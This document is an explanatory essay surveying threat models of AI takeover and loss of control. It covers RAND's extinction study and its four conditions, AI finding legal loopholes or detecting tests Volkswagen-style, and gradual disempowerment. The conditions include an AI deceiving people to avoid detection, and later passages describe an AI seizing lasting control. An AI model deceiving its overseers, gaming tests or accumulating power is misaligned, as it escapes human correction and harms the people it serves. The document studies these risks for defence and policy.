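In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the research organisation RAND tried to work out whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

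They found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the planet. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), said the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

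Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they were unsure how AI would help cause it.

They identified four things an AI would need:

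1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid detection.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. He opposed halting AI development because people value its benefits. He recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would help whether or not AI is the danger.

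An AI might use some other method, such as the bioweapons in *AI 2027*, and the team acknowledged that an attacker could combine several methods. The four conditions are more useful than the overall conclusion because defenders can try to deny an AI any one of them.

The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that people who seize power seldom kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population of nine million. An AI that gained control in this way would then have unlimited time to do whatever it wanted. One commenter fairly replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction, but the study therefore offers little reassurance about a lasting loss of control.

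An AI that kept people alive could have them run its power stations, so it would not need to meet RAND's fourth condition, or the first. But the occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because other countries were still fighting Germany. A show of force gives lasting control only if nobody outside can reverse it, which supports Buterin's case for distributing control of physical security widely.

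### Loopholes in the law

In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) applies the idea of hacking to any system of rules. A hack, in his sense, follows the rules but defeats their purpose. For example, a tax code takes in facts about a person's income and produces a bill. Its loopholes are vulnerabilities, and tax-avoidance schemes are exploits.

A company could give an AI the world's tax codes or financial regulations and ask it to find profitable loopholes. An AI could also exploit a loophole by accident while pursuing an ordinary goal. Schneier considers the accidental case worse, because people might never find out. In 2015 investigators caught Volkswagen using software that detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them. Engineers had designed that cheat deliberately, but an AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at the same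 solution without any concept of cheating, and its owners would see only that the engine performed very well.

This requires no malice, since people never state their goals completely. Someone who asks a colleague to get coffee doesn't have to add that the colleague shouldn't steal it from a stranger. *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (Schneier, 2026) objects to describing such cases as AI "going rogue", because the phrase takes responsibility away from the people who gave the instructions, often the AI companies themselves.

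Some early evidence suggests that AI can find legal loopholes. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers who used language models to find a substantial number of vulnerabilities in German law. As far as they knew, nobody had recorded any of them before. They published only those they thought could not be used to cause serious harm. A court may still refuse to accept a possible loophole that a model finds.

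The researchers say that courts neutralise most exploits of the law by interpreting it. Ordinary software lacks this defence because a computer runs whatever its code permits, whereas a judge can rule against a scheme that follows the words of a law but defeats its purpose. Britain, for example, has had a general rule against abusive tax arrangements since 2013. But courts are slow, and they can act only on cases that somebody notices and brings.

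Schneier accepts that AI can also help defenders find flaws, but according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks legislatures move far too slowly to close loopholes the way software companies patch code. He made the same comparison in Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* (2023). If AI reveals 50 usable loopholes a year and a legislature closes ten, 200 are open after five years. If both sides search twice as fast but the legislature still closes only ten, 450 are open. Defenders therefore gain little from being equally able to find loopholes unless they can also close them faster.

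Checking laws before they take effect looks more promising. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, mentions tools that use mathematical logic to verify software. Microsoft used one to catch faulty device drivers before they shipped. Lawmakers could similarly have AI search a bill for loopholes before they vote on it, and the German researchers suggest using advanced AI to make legislation harder to exploit. But someone would still have to decide what the law was meant to achieve, and legislators often pass a vague text because they disagree about that.

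Politics can also make tax loopholes harder to fix than bugs in a web browser, because the people who profit from a loophole can pay lobbyists to defend it, while hardly anyone campaigns to keep a bug. In *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?*, Schneier (2023) expected that the AI that finds new loopholes would work for a multinational financial corporation's clients rather than for the public. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, Schneier (2026) wrote that AI could help legislators depend less on lobbyists, make enforcement fairer and give more people access to the courts, and that real examples of all these uses already exist.

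Most of this would be misuse or damaging disruption rather than a loss of control. But a misaligned AI could also use loopholes to gain money or influence lawfully.

### Losing influence without an attack

An AI might also gain power by persuading people to hand it over. Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them, so that a superintelligent persuader would face a person advised by a slightly weaker AI. He cites a Taiwanese app that runs on the user's phone and checks messages for scams and rumours. He admits that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and programmers had them. The idea depends heavily on the adviser's loyalty, which is hard to verify. Still, this threat involves an attacker, and a defender can take steps against it.

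*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a loss of control without an attacker. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of this work, institutions will have less reason to serve people. A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies depends less on its citizens' cooperation. The effects can reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws in ways that speed up the replacement of workers.

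Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI saves money, and one that refuses may lose its customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such steps could together lead to an existential catastrophe, even if AI improves only incrementally and no system is openly hostile. Their scenario is a much more extreme version of the passive loss of control described in the 2025 edition of the International Report.

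In a gradual loss of control, the people who would have to defend human influence are often the same people who are giving it away, and for good reasons, so "attacker" and "defender" describe the situation poorly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents contributing and no single defining event. The problem is more like pollution than war. A factory owner who cleans up alone pays the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, so cleaning up usually requires a rule that applies to everyone.

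Defending with AI could even make the problem worse. If hospitals use AI to guard their networks, parliaments use it to search bills for loopholes and courts use it to clear their backlogs, each may become safer or fairer while people make fewer of the decisions. This need not happen, since a legislator who uses AI to understand a bill gains influence and loses it only by voting as the AI recommends without reading the bill.

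*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two versions of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or political unrest might well interrupt that progress. Governments could tax or restrict AI long before citizens became powerless, and voters who were losing their jobs would have a strong reason to demand it.

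Making AIs loyal to their separate owners does not solve this problem, because the problem comes from competition among those owners. An AI loyal to a company can still help that company replace its workers, even if every person has an AI that serves their interests and could warn them and help them organise.

Gradual disempowerment is easier to prevent than Bostrom's sudden takeover in at least one respect, because it gives people time to act while they still hold the votes, property and legal authority to reverse course. But as it progressed, they would lose the influence they need to stop it. Thezvi is more pessimistic and thinks that a data centre full of AI geniuses that peacefully joined the economy would effectively take it over. This assumes that the AI would be far more capable than people in nearly every field and that laws would let it accumulate wealth and power.

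Governments could look for early signs that citizens are losing influence by tracking how much government revenue still comes from people's wages and how often officials overturn an AI's recommendations. A fall in the share of revenue from wages would not prove that citizens had lost influence, because they could own the companies that replaced them. If officials almost never overturned a recommendation, either the AI would be very good or nobody would be checking, and an auditor could find out which by inserting some bad recommendations.
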